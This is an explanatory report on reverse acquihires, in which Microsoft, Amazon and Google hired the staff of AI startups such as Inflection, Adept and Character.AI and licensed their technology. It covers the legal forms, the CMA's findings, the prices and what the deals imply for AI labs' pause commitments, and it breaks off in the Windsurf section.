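# Reverse acquihires of AI startups by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, 2024–2025

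## What is a reverse acquihire, and when is an AI lab bound?

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the AI startup Inflection, and almost all of its roughly seventy employees. Microsoft also paid Inflection $620 million for a licence to its technology and $30 million for an agreement not to sue, according to *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026). Microsoft never bought the company, which continued under new managers, who shifted its business from a consumer chatbot to selling its technology to businesses.

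Lawyers and journalists use the term "reverse acquihire" for a deal in which a large company (the hiring firm) hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology, while the startup stays a separate company. The remaining company is the startup after its leaders and staff have left. The licence is usually non-exclusive, meaning that the startup still owns the technology and may license it to others.

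Microsoft, Amazon and Google made at least five deals of this kind with AI startups within sixteen months. Microsoft announced the Inflection hires on 19 March 2024. Adept announced on 28 June 2024 that its founders and part of its team were leaving for Amazon. Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August 2024 and the leaders of Windsurf in July 2025. Fridman also counts Amazon's August 2024 hiring of the founders of Covariant, a robotics startup. The other four startups worked on language models or software built on them.

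The deals have drawn attention mainly as a problem for competition law, but they also matter for a proposal from AI safety that developers commit to stop training or releasing models if certain dangers appear. Such a commitment may achieve less than it seems to if a developer's staff can leave together and resume the work at a firm that has not made one. How far the deals with Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf support that worry depends on what an AI lab consists of and whom a company's commitment binds.

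### How the form differs from buying a company

A buyer who wants a whole company normally buys its shares. The company gets a new owner but keeps its code, its staff and its obligations, including any promises it has made. In an asset purchase, the buyer buys listed items from the company, such as patents, machines or a product line, and the seller keeps the rest.

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware. Section 271 of the Delaware Code, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure* (2025), allows a board to sell "all or substantially all" of a company's assets only if shareholders holding a majority of the voting stock approve. The statute does not define "substantially all". Delaware judges consider whether the assets are vital to the company's operations, and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's purpose, as the law firm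 Faegre Drinker explains in *The Corporate Guide*.

In ordinary recruitment, a person accepts an offer from a new employer and resigns from the old one, which has no say and receives nothing.

An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly to obtain its staff. In the classic version described by Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025), the buyer pays two groups. The startup's shareholders receive money in return for shares, some assets or an agreement not to sue. The engineers receive pay that they earn over time, which gives them a reason to stay. The typical seller had failed to raise its next round of funding and was close to liquidation.

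In a reverse acquihire, the hiring company pays the startup's team and investors, as in an ordinary acquihire, but does not buy the startup. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, in the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, lists the usual parts as pay for the team, a non-exclusive licence to the startup's intellectual property, and a waiver of the startup's claims over the hiring. The licence lets the engineers continue their earlier work at the new employer, since much of what they know is in code and tools that belong to the startup. Kazimirov, who calls these deals "quasi-mergers" in the online publication ProMarket, offers another explanation for the payment. He says it cashes out the startup's investors and keeps the remaining company alive, and that the hiring firm has little interest in the technology itself. Both explanations can be true of one deal, and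 the price alone does not show which mattered more.

| Form | What moves | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruitment | One person, with that person's skills | The person |
| Share purchase | Ownership of the company, which keeps everything it has and owes | Each shareholder who sells |
| Asset purchase | The assets on the list | The seller's board, and a majority of the voting stock if the assets are substantially all it has |
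| Acquihire | The company or its assets, with the staff | As for a share or asset purchase, and each employee who is to stay |
| Reverse acquihire | The staff who accept offers, and permission to use the technology | Each of those employees; the startup, for the licence and the waiver; any shareholder who gives up claims |

The distinction between the last two rows of the table is less clear than it looks. Some classic acquihires already consisted of little more than job offers and a payment for an agreement not to sue. Broughman and colleagues distinguish the 2024 deals by the condition of the startups. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were each valued at $1 billion or more, and none was close to liquidation.

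A high valuation doesn't prove that a business is thriving. The UK's merger authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that Inflection had not managed to increase or maintain its number of chatbot users.

Other deals combine a share purchase with a reverse acquihire. In June 2025, for example, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the startup Scale AI and hired its chief executive and some of its leading engineers.

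The choice of form matters because of merger control, the law that lets authorities review, block or undo combinations of businesses to protect competition for the benefit of consumers. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) also requires the parties to notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets, because merged businesses are hard to separate.

The hiring firms treated a reverse acquihire as neither kind of purchase. Fridman concludes that the firms chose the form to avoid review, as do Broughman and colleagues. Competition on the Merits disputes this because US agencies can investigate a deal they were not notified of and can sue after it closes. It argues that the firms gained speed and the advantage of defending a finished deal in court. Both sides agree that no waiting period delayed the transfer of staff. For a lab that has promised to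 stop, this may matter more than the dispute, because its people could be working elsewhere before any authority had formed a view.

### What an AI lab consists of

The CMA names computing power, data and expertise as three key inputs to a foundation model, which is a model trained on vast amounts of data that can be adapted to many tasks. A developer first "pre-trains" the model, often on text from the public web, and may then fine-tune it on smaller datasets to add particular skills or behaviour. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. A working lab also has these weights, the code used to train and run them, and contracts with suppliers, customers and investors.

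A company can own or control most of what an AI lab uses. Code that employees write at work normally belongs to the employer. The legal status of model weights is less settled, but in practice the company holds the files, keeps them secret and decides who may use them. It owns whatever data it has created or bought, though others can collect the same public web text. Computing power comes from specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent under contracts with cloud companies. Inflection built its cluster with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave.

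A startup owns its patents, code and model files, but not its employees. It can protect specific secrets, and a former employee who copies files or discloses confidential designs risks a lawsuit. But when employees leave, they take their know-how with them, which is broader practical knowledge such as which training runs failed and why, which shortcuts work, and who is good at what.

In the Adept deal, for example, Amazon hired the chief executive and key employees but needed a licence for Adept's AI systems and datasets, as ABC News reported in *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*.

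The CMA considers a company's team, which the company cannot own, to be the core of the business. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so existing intellectual property soon loses its competitive value unless a capable team keeps developing it. Fridman similarly counts know-how and business information as an AI startup's most important assets.

A team without chips cannot train a large model, and computing power is among a developer's largest costs. This helps explain why such teams go to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which already had the chips and the money but lacked some of the people. Computing power has also become a recruiting tool. Fridman notes that Meta reportedly promised engineers a set number of chips for their own research.

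### Binding a company and binding its people

The most basic of the ways a lab can make a promise legally binding is to put it in its charter, the founding document that binds a corporation and those who run it. A charter can limit what directors may do with the company's property. The Delaware Supreme Court heard a dispute over the charter of the company Stream, which required a majority vote of one class of stockholders for any disposal of "all or substantially all of the assets or intellectual property of the company". A lab could write a similar clause to stop its directors from handing over its models.

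The company can also become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board to balance that benefit with the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on directors' duties when control of a public benefit corporation is for sale. Under the court's Revlon standard, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this standard does not apply to directors of a public benefit corporation (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026). The ruling gives directors room to put the public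 benefit ahead of a higher offer. It does not require them to stop work, because a director who must balance three interests can reasonably decide to continue.

The third instrument is a contract, which can be more exact. A lab might promise a government, an investor or a group of rival labs that it will halt training if a test gives a certain result, and the other party could then ask a court to enforce the promise.

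All of these instruments apply to the company and to the people who make its decisions while they hold their posts. An engineer who resigns no longer acts for the company. She must still keep its information confidential and leave its files behind, but its promise to halt training never bound her personally unless she signed one herself.

Employers have few ways to keep employees from leaving. California, where much of the AI industry works, largely refuses to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Kazimirov, although critical of the deals, argues that courts cannot and should not use injunctions to restrict employees' movement.

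In 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal power to do. Altman said he would set up a lab inside Microsoft, and a majority of OpenAI's engineers signed a letter warning that they would go with him. Broughman and colleagues recount that the board reinstated him within days. Microsoft did not have to buy or license anything. No one was trying to enforce a promise to stop training, so the dispute shows only that a credible threat of mass departure can lead a board to reverse a decision it was entitled to make.

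### Pause commitments and the limits of the comparison

A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training or deploying AI models under stated conditions. A lab is bound if its pause commitment is enforceable, meaning that someone other than its own management (a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract) can compel it to stop. A published safety policy that the company can rewrite at will is not enforceable, even if the company sincerely intends to follow it. An unbound firm is a developer that is not under that commitment. It may have strict safety rules of its own, and may even have promised to pause under other conditions, but it is free to do the work that the bound lab has promised to stop.

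There is no public evidence that Inflection, Adept, Character.AI or Windsurf was under a pause commitment. The four deals show that a large firm can obtain an AI startup's leaders, much of its staff and the use of its technology without buying the company. Any conclusion about a bound lab is an inference by analogy, and the two situations differ in ways that could matter.

The four startups' directors had no pause commitment to consider when the startups agreed to the licences. Directors of a bound lab might have to refuse such a licence. The lab's staff might also respond differently to an offer to continue the work elsewhere. Some would have joined because of the commitment and would turn the offer down. Others might find it most attractive just when the pause took effect and the lab stopped the work they came to do.

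## How did Microsoft obtain Inflection's staff and technology without buying the company?

Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees and signed four related agreements, covering a licence, a promise not to sue, a larger loan facility and technical support. It also took over computing capacity. The most detailed official account is the CMA's full decision on the deal, published in October 2024. It draws on internal documents from both companies, including papers for Microsoft's board, and on evidence from Suleyman, investors and rival developers. The published version omits every price, the number of staff who moved and many of the parties' reasons. Journalists have reported the main prices, partly from unnamed sources.

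### Inflection before March 2024

Suleyman, Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind. Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, had led development of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Hoffman, a venture capitalist, sat on the boards of Inflection and Microsoft. The company was a public benefit corporation whose purpose included improving human well-being and productivity with AI, according to Inflection AI's *An Inflection point*.

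Investors put $225 million into Inflection in 2022 and $1.3 billion in June 2023, when they valued it at $4 billion. The 2023 money was a mix of cash and cloud credit, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. A startup can spend cloud credit only on the provider's computers.

Microsoft invested in both of Inflection's funding rounds, though most of the money came from others, including Nvidia, Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Information's *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* reports these details, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes it at length in *This is Expensive Coffee*. Before hiring Inflection's staff, Microsoft had also given the startup a line of credit, for a purpose the CMA withheld.

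Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot, in May 2023. It wanted Pi to be a companion that offered friendly conversation and advice, and it trained its own models and fine-tuned them for what it called emotional intelligence. The latest model, Inflection-2.5, performed about as well on common benchmarks as many competitors' models and cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones, according to Microsoft and another party whose name the CMA withheld. In March 2024 Inflection claimed that Pi had more than a million daily users. The CMA ranked Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by UK website visits in February 2024, excluding visits through apps, with a share of no more than 5%.

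Inflection struggled to turn its personal chatbot, Pi, into a business. Microsoft told the CMA that it believed Inflection had not yet made money from its products. Suleyman said in the week of the deal that the company had not found an effective business model, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Scooping Up Most of Staff*. Inflection had begun to plan an "AI studio" that would adapt its models for companies, and had opened a waiting list. The CMA found very few internal documents about this plan from before the deal, and in those Inflection treated it as secondary to Pi.

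Inflection was, however, building a cluster with Nvidia and CoreWeave that was to hold more than 22,000 H100s, Nvidia's chips for training AI models, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft forms new AI division led by Inflection, DeepMind cofounder*. Suleyman claimed that this was about three times the computing power behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. OpenAI had not published a figure to check this against.

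### From letter of intent to announcement

The CMA withheld the start and end dates of the talks. The earliest step it dates is a letter of intent, a preliminary document recording what the parties plan to agree, of 1 March 2024. Microsoft's board papers on the deal are dated 12 March, and Inflection prepared slides for a board meeting on 13 March.

Microsoft and Inflection signed the technical support agreement on 18 March. They probably signed the other three agreements at the same time, because the CMA refers to a single signing, though it withheld the date. On 19 March, Suleyman told Inflection's staff about the deal at a company event, and both companies announced it publicly. The CMA treats the deal as completed that day, eighteen days after the letter of intent.

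### The job offers

Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees and to one recruit who had not yet started. Everyone who accepted ended their contract with Inflection and signed a new one with Microsoft. Their employment did not transfer automatically, as it can under UK employment rules when a business changes hands.

Microsoft told the CMA that individuals had chosen to resign, that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that nobody could be certain how many would move. Some Inflection employees stayed or went to other employers. Chief executive Satya Nadella wrote in a message to Microsoft staff, published as *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), that "several members of the Inflection team" had chosen to join.

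The CMA describes a much larger movement, in which the vast majority of Inflection's employees moved, including supporting staff as well as the core technical team. Inflection also cooperated, unlike an ordinary employer losing staff to a competitor. In the letter of intent, Inflection and Microsoft both made a commitment intended to keep the team together, but the CMA withheld its content.

By hiring the whole team, Microsoft got people who, the CMA observes, already had established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working, and could start on its products immediately. Recruiting the same number of engineers one at a time would not have given Microsoft this. Two competitors told the CMA that Inflection's main strengths included its engineers and managers. Another person who gave evidence, whose name the CMA withheld, thought the team had a strong reputation but that some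 other teams were as good.

Microsoft presented such moves as normal for the industry, giving the CMA examples of AI teams that had moved between established firms and startups. It predicted that the teams making such moves would probably get larger as the number of AI researchers and executives grew. Microsoft was defending itself, but later deals fit the prediction.

Little is public about what the staff received. Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* describes some of Suleyman's package, citing an unnamed source at Microsoft. He was to receive a salary, performance bonuses and Microsoft shares that he would earn over ten years. The amount depended on the going rate for someone of his standing, how he and his division performed, and how much of Inflection he owned. Suleyman apparently received, as pay from Microsoft, some of the value that a founder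 would get for his stake in a share purchase.

### The licence and the promise not to sue

The non-exclusive licence let Microsoft use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. According to the CMA, it covered everything relevant to developing foundation models and chatbots. It would not have covered improvements that Inflection made after the agreement, unless the terms that the CMA withheld extended it.

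The parties have given different accounts of the licence's purpose. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted its new employees to be able to use their know-how without risking litigation. A Microsoft source similarly said, in the report that Siegler quotes, that the licence protected Microsoft from lawsuits by Inflection's investors if the former staff did similar work, even if Microsoft never used the software. Siegler thought Microsoft would not have bought the licence if it could have managed without one. But both companies confirmed to Fast Company that Microsoft was paying for the right to sell access to Inflection's model over several years through Azure, its cloud computing service.

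A licence to all of Inflection's technology could both let Microsoft use that technology and protect it legally when former Inflection staff continued their work there. The CMA concluded that the staff and the licence together enabled the team to continue Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. If Microsoft's explanation to the CMA gives the main reason for the licence, most of the money it paid Inflection was for legal protection.

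In the waiver and release, Inflection and its equity holders gave up any claims against Microsoft for approaching and hiring Inflection's staff. Inflection also gave Microsoft something else in this agreement, but the CMA did not disclose what it was.

Microsoft would make the job offers, and enter into the licence and the remaining agreements, only if Inflection and its equity holders had agreed not to sue. Employees made their own decisions about the offers, but only after their employer and its owners had agreed to this. Microsoft could have approached the staff without such an agreement and risked a lawsuit. It paid for consent instead, which gave Inflection and its investors some say over the deal.

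### The loan, the support team and the computing clusters

Microsoft needed Inflection to survive, at least for a time, because the deal depended on it remaining a separate company. If Inflection had collapsed as soon as its staff left, creditors or investors might also have challenged the deal. The CMA does not say that Microsoft acted for these reasons, but two of the agreements helped Inflection keep operating.

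Microsoft also increased its line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. The Information, as quoted by Siegler, described a renegotiated facility of $140 million meant to help Inflection finance its operations and pay for Microsoft services. It is not clear whether $140 million was the amount before or after the increase.

The other was the transition services agreement. Microsoft agreed, for a limited period, to set aside a team of the former Inflection employees it had hired, who would give their old company engineering and technical help when needed. Inflection was hiring new people who had to learn systems they had not built, and the former staff could show them how those systems worked.

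This agreement is good evidence that Inflection's know-how had moved to Microsoft. Inflection still owned its code, models and chatbot, but it needed help from Microsoft employees to keep operating. The CMA cited the agreement in response to Microsoft's argument that the licence only protected the new hires from lawsuits. In the CMA's view, Microsoft had acquired almost all of Inflection's employees, together with their know-how and the use of the company's intellectual property.

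The CMA does not include the computing clusters in its main list of agreements, but mentions them later in its decision. It says in one place that Microsoft "acquired compute clusters" and in another that Microsoft acquired access to them. It withheld how many chips were involved, what Microsoft paid and why Microsoft wanted them. The CMA assessed the clusters as part of the transaction because Suleyman had referred to them when he told Inflection's staff about the deal, but its conclusion about the staff and the licence did not depend on them.

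Bloomberg reported on 22 March that Inflection, with far fewer staff, was trying to pass on some of its computing capacity and get a partial refund from CoreWeave. This fits the CMA's account, although Bloomberg did not say that Microsoft was taking the capacity. Inflection no longer planned to build consumer products on the same scale, so it had less use for thousands of training chips that were costly to keep.

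Siegler noticed that 22,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each would cost $660 million, close to what Microsoft paid in total, and wondered whether this was a coincidence. It probably was, because Inflection's request for a refund suggests that it was renting at least some of the capacity from CoreWeave, and it could not have sold rented chips to Microsoft. The companies also attributed the money to a licence and a waiver.

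### The price

The published decision contains no figures for any of these items, so the known prices come from the press.

| Item | Reported amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | $620 million | Bloomberg; Fast Company |
| Waiver and release | About $30 million | Bloomberg |
| Waiver and release | $33 million | Fast Company |
| Line of credit | $140 million | The Information, quoted by Siegler |
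| Pay for the staff who moved | Not disclosed | |
| Computing clusters | Not disclosed | |
| Licence, waiver and pay together | Probably over $1 billion | Fast Company |

The licence fee is the best-supported figure because both companies confirmed it. The estimate of more than $1 billion comes from one unnamed source with direct knowledge of the deal, and the outlet could not learn how many employees had moved or what most of them were paid. Inflection would have to repay anything it borrowed under the line of credit, but Microsoft's board papers still included a sum for the credit in the company's expected total spending.

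Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, roughly a sixth of the $4 billion at which investors had valued the startup nine months earlier. That valuation was for the whole company, whereas Microsoft's payments did not buy ownership of the company or its technology. Inflection passed some of the money on to its investors, who got back slightly more than they had put in.

### The reasons each side gave

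Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option, because combining the two businesses would have brought no material gains. It had already built and invested in Copilot, its own AI assistant, and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

Other evidence supports the claim that Microsoft had little interest in Pi. Few of its internal documents mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft responded to Inflection's plans as it did to those of stronger rivals. Its documents did frequently cite the leadership and experience of Inflection's founders, so Microsoft evidently wanted the staff more than Pi.

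Microsoft's explanation is weaker as a reason for choosing this form of deal, because a buyer can purchase a company and close the products it does not want, as buyers in ordinary acquihires often do. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its account "to an extent", and that some of them pointed to two further motives. The CMA withheld both, so the published text does not show whether avoiding merger review was one of them, as Fridman and others believe.

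In public, Nadella talked about products. He wrote to staff that Microsoft needed the capability and capacity to innovate, and that "there is no franchise value in our industry", apparently meaning that past success gives a company no lasting protection. Copilot had drawn complaints in February about bizarre and disturbing answers. In Fortune's *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (2024), Nadella said Pi had shown him that pre-training was necessary but not sufficient, and that "the post-training step may be everything". Post-training includes fine-tuning, which Inflection's staff had used to give Pi its tone. Much of what they learned from this work was know-how.

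The CMA also received an account from an Inflection insider whose name it withheld. The person was probably Suleyman, because a submission of the same date describes handpicking the team. According to this account, Inflection had difficulty developing Pi to the standard it needed to compete with the leading models, and the deal let the team continue working on consumer AI with Microsoft's financial resources while the remaining company turned to business customers.

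The CMA's evidence on Inflection's investors is similar, though heavily redacted. One person told the CMA that the startup had considered ideas such as selling to businesses, but that Suleyman wanted something else, which the CMA withheld. Inflection then decided that the deal was the right course because it could concentrate on its AI studio. The CMA's decision originally attributed another undisclosed wish to Microsoft, but the CMA later corrected this to Suleyman.

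In *The new Inflection* (2024), Inflection AI presented the change as an opportunity. It wrote that it had long planned to offer its technology to developers and businesses, and that people had told it "countless times" that they could not reproduce Pi's style with publicly available models. The CMA's evidence suggests this account was too favorable. One potential customer had considered testing Inflection's model but thought rivals were improving faster, and another thought nothing about it stood out.

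The CMA judged the evidence broadly consistent with the main reasons the parties gave. Staff who wanted to keep building a personal AI went to Microsoft. A lack of money and users had held them back at Inflection, and Microsoft could supply both. Inflection kept the plan it had previously treated as secondary.

### The position on 19 March 2024

On the day of the announcement, Suleyman, who had led Inflection's staff of about seventy, became an executive vice president of Microsoft and chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI. He joined the company's senior leadership team and reported to Nadella. Simonyan became the division's chief scientist. Nadella also moved existing groups under Suleyman, including the teams responsible for Copilot, the search engine Bing and the web browser Edge.

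Nadella assured staff that OpenAI remained Microsoft's most important AI partner and that Microsoft would keep building products on OpenAI's models. Inflection's team was therefore joining a company that already had access to some of the strongest models available and the computing power to run them.

Sean White, who had previously led research and development at Mozilla, became Inflection's chief executive. Hoffman stayed on its board. Inflection told users that Pi would not change immediately and that it would not share their data with third parties without their explicit consent. Microsoft later told the CMA that none of the agreements transferred Pi, its users or their data, and that it had no plan to move those users to its own services.

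Inflection's new business was not ready, as the interface through which customers would use its model was not yet available. Inflection said that it would host the model, Inflection-2.5, on Microsoft's Azure and later on other cloud services. Microsoft also held a licence to Inflection's technology, had invested in both of its funding rounds, and was lending it money and providing engineers to help run its systems. Inflection was still legally a separate company that controlled its own technology, but its daily work now depended largely on Microsoft.

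Neither Nadella's message nor Inflection's announcement mentioned a licence fee, the waiver or the new terms of the loan. The Information made the price public two days later.

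## How did the Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf deals differ?

Within sixteen months of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made two, with Character.AI and Windsurf. In each, the larger company offered jobs to the startup's leaders and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. A smaller share of the staff moved than at Inflection, and Google reportedly paid several times what Microsoft had paid. The evidence is thinner than for Inflection. It is mainly short company statements and press reports, and the reported prices all come from unnamed sources.

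### Adept and Amazon, June 2024

David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, started Adept in 2022 with a group of researchers, several of them from Google. Two of the founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's language models. Adept wanted to train transformers to operate other software. *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024) describes an assistant that could take figures from documents, put them in a spreadsheet, draw charts and turn the results into a slide presentation. The industry calls such programs agents.

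Adept raised $350 million in March 2023, reportedly at a valuation of $1 billion or more. It raised over $410 million in all, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Microsoft was an investor and also had a commercial agreement with Adept.

Adept trained its own models, and the cost kept rising. It gave an eye-catching demonstration in 2022 but struggled to win major customers. *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (Kazimirov, 2025) says it never released a product to the public. Vaswani and Parmar had left within a year to start Essential AI, which pursued a similar idea.

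By the spring of 2024 Adept was looking for a buyer or a partner. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it held talks with Meta, which decided against a deal. On 18 June Garfinkle and Goldman reported that Adept had also been talking to Microsoft. Two of their sources said that Adept had signed a term sheet, a preliminary outline of a deal's main terms, and that the deal was not a standard acquisition. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". This did not rule out a reverse acquihire, but Microsoft did not make one, and on 28 June Adept announced that its leaders were joining Amazon.

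Luan moved to Amazon with four other Adept founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. At the time, Rohit Prasad led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. He introduced the recruits in a staff memo, which Amazon gave to the news site GeekWire. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* reports that Luan was to lead a new home for most of them, a team called AGI Autonomy, as well as an existing Amazon group that used AI models to automate work. A few product designers went to Amazon's devices division.

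Prasad mentioned only the founders and "a few other" team members, but the group was larger. Amazon said that about 20 people would remain at Adept. LinkedIn listed about 100 employees, which would mean that four in five had left. Five weeks after the deal, *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Adept still had about a third of its employees. In a letter, three US senators cited a report that "close to 66%" of the staff had gone to Amazon (Office of Senator Wyden, 2024). These two figures and Amazon's are consistent if Adept had about 60 employees by June and about 40 of them moved. LinkedIn's count may have included people who had left earlier and not updated their profiles.

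The licence covered Adept's agent technology, its multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) and a few datasets. Prasad wrote that it would speed up Amazon's plans for agents that automate office software. Amazon, however, said the deal was not an acquisition because it was not interested in owning Adept's business and technology.

Albergotti accepts Amazon's explanation. He argues that Adept's assets were its people, its business selling to companies and its models, and that Amazon wanted only the people. The models would soon be out of date. Amazon could have hired the people without paying Adept, but the founders did not want their investors to lose money, and some of the founders might one day need investors for another startup.

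Amazon's two statements are compatible, since a company can want to use technology without wanting to own it. Albergotti's argument is strongest for the models. Datasets, some of which Amazon also asked for, can keep their value for longer because a developer can use them to train the next model. The licence therefore probably had some practical use to Amazon, though nothing public shows how much of the price it accounted for.

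Amazon declined to disclose the terms of the Adept deal. People briefed on it told Albergotti that Adept would receive about $25 million and that its investors, who had put in $414 million, would roughly get their money back with money from Amazon. Excluding whatever Amazon agreed to pay the staff, these figures suggest a total of roughly $440 million, less than half of Adept's last valuation.

Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became its chief executive, and Tim Weingarten remained head of product. Adept said in a blog post that building both general intelligence and a product for businesses would have required it to focus much of its attention on raising money for models. It said it would now concentrate on agents, using its existing models, data and software. Kazimirov doubted that this could last, because the models were already becoming obsolete and Adept had lost much of its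 capacity to replace them.

Amazon later said that Adept had chosen its new direction before Amazon became involved, according to Mobile World Live's *Amazon draws FTC scrutiny over hiring of Adept AI staff*. It presented the moves as a choice by employees who wanted to keep working on foundation models, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection's staff. Adept's talks with Meta and Microsoft support part of Amazon's account, since they show that the startup was already looking for a way out. They do not show that Adept would have stopped developing larger models without another company offering to hire its researchers to continue that work.

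### Character.AI and Google, August 2024

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked at Google on Meena and LaMDA, two early conversational models. Shazeer was also an author of the 2017 transformer paper. They left when Google decided not to release their chatbot, and founded Character.AI in 2021. Shazeer later told Bloomberg that they left because some things were easier to do at a startup.

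Character.AI let people create chatbots that imitated real or fictional characters and talk to those made by others. Users had made millions of chatbots and sent about 371 million messages to one based on a character from the video game Genshin Impact, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Malaysia (2024). In June 2024 the company added voice calls. By autumn it had 20 million monthly users, mostly aged 13 to 25, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race*. Character.AI had a far larger audience than Inflection's Pi and, unlike Adept, had a widely used product.

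Character.AI had raised $193 million from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024). The 2023 round valued the startup at $1 billion, and it had discussed a $5 billion valuation in early talks with investors that year. Google had also talked to Character.AI in late 2023 about investing hundreds of millions of dollars. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was reportedly interested in buying the startup.

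Character.AI trained its own models, which Dominic Perella, who took over as interim chief executive, said had become "insanely expensive". He also said the company was divided between employees who wanted to train the most advanced models possible and those from consumer businesses who wanted to concentrate on the product. Google's deal separated these groups, much as Amazon's had separated Adept's model researchers from the people selling to businesses.

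Character.AI announced on 2 August 2024 that Shazeer, De Freitas and some of its researchers would join Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. Google described the group as Shazeer and "a small number of his colleagues". Kazimirov, citing The Information, says the two founders and 30 researchers left a company of about 130 employees, which is about a quarter of the staff. Capital Brief, citing a Financial Times interview with Perella, puts the share at 20%. On either figure, about a hundred people stayed.

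Google's non-exclusive licence covered Character.AI's "current LLM [large language model] technology", according to the startup's announcement, quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. The word "current" suggests that Google had no claim on later improvements. Google also needed the technology less than Amazon needed Adept's. It already trained leading language models, and Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on some of their predecessors there. A licence may still have been useful as protection against lawsuits, the reason Microsoft gave in the Inflection case.

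Character.AI said only that the deal would bring it more funding. An unnamed source cited in The Edge Malaysia said that investors would sell their shares at a price valuing the company at $2.5 billion, two and a half times its 2023 valuation. In September, Kruppa and Thomas (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* that Google had paid about $2.7 billion, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the deal.

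One figure is the value placed on the shares, and the other is the sum Google paid. If both are right, the difference of about $200 million could include money that stayed in the company. This would fit Perella's statement that the deal gave Character.AI enough to operate for eighteen months, though the sources do not give this explanation.

According to the Journal, Google required Shazeer's return as part of the deal. He had resigned from Google in 2021 to start a company. In a passage that Futurism quotes, the newspaper also reported that people widely saw his return as the main reason for the payment. Much of the money went to buying out investors, and Google also obtained De Freitas, about thirty researchers and a licence, so Futurism overstates when it treats almost the whole sum as the cost of one engineer. Still, Google seems to have made a deal worth billions depend on one named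 person, whereas Microsoft told the CMA that none of its offers to Inflection's staff depended on how many colleagues accepted.

Perella had been Character.AI's general counsel. The company said that most of its team would stay and continue to build the product. According to Kazimirov, it planned to stop developing its own language models and build on freely available ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Its founders had gone to Google to continue developing models.

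### OpenAI's lapsed purchase of Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, made a tool that helps programmers write and edit code, and sold it to businesses. It had about 250 employees in July 2025. Unlike the other three startups, Windsurf had been close to an outright sale to another AI company before the Google deal.

In early May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf. The same day, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised on X that a big announcement would come the next day. No announcement came, as *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* recounts.

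Telecom Live's *Why and how Microsoft may have ‘killed’ OpenAI’s $3 billion acquisition* cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI and Windsurf had signed a letter of intent. The sources also said that "waterfall" agreements, which set how much each group of investors receives from a sale and in what order, were in place for Windsurf's investors. Windsurf had also given OpenAI a period of exclusivity, during which a seller normally may not negotiate with other buyers. On 11 July OpenAI confirmed that this period had expired, which left Windsurf free to make a deal with another company.

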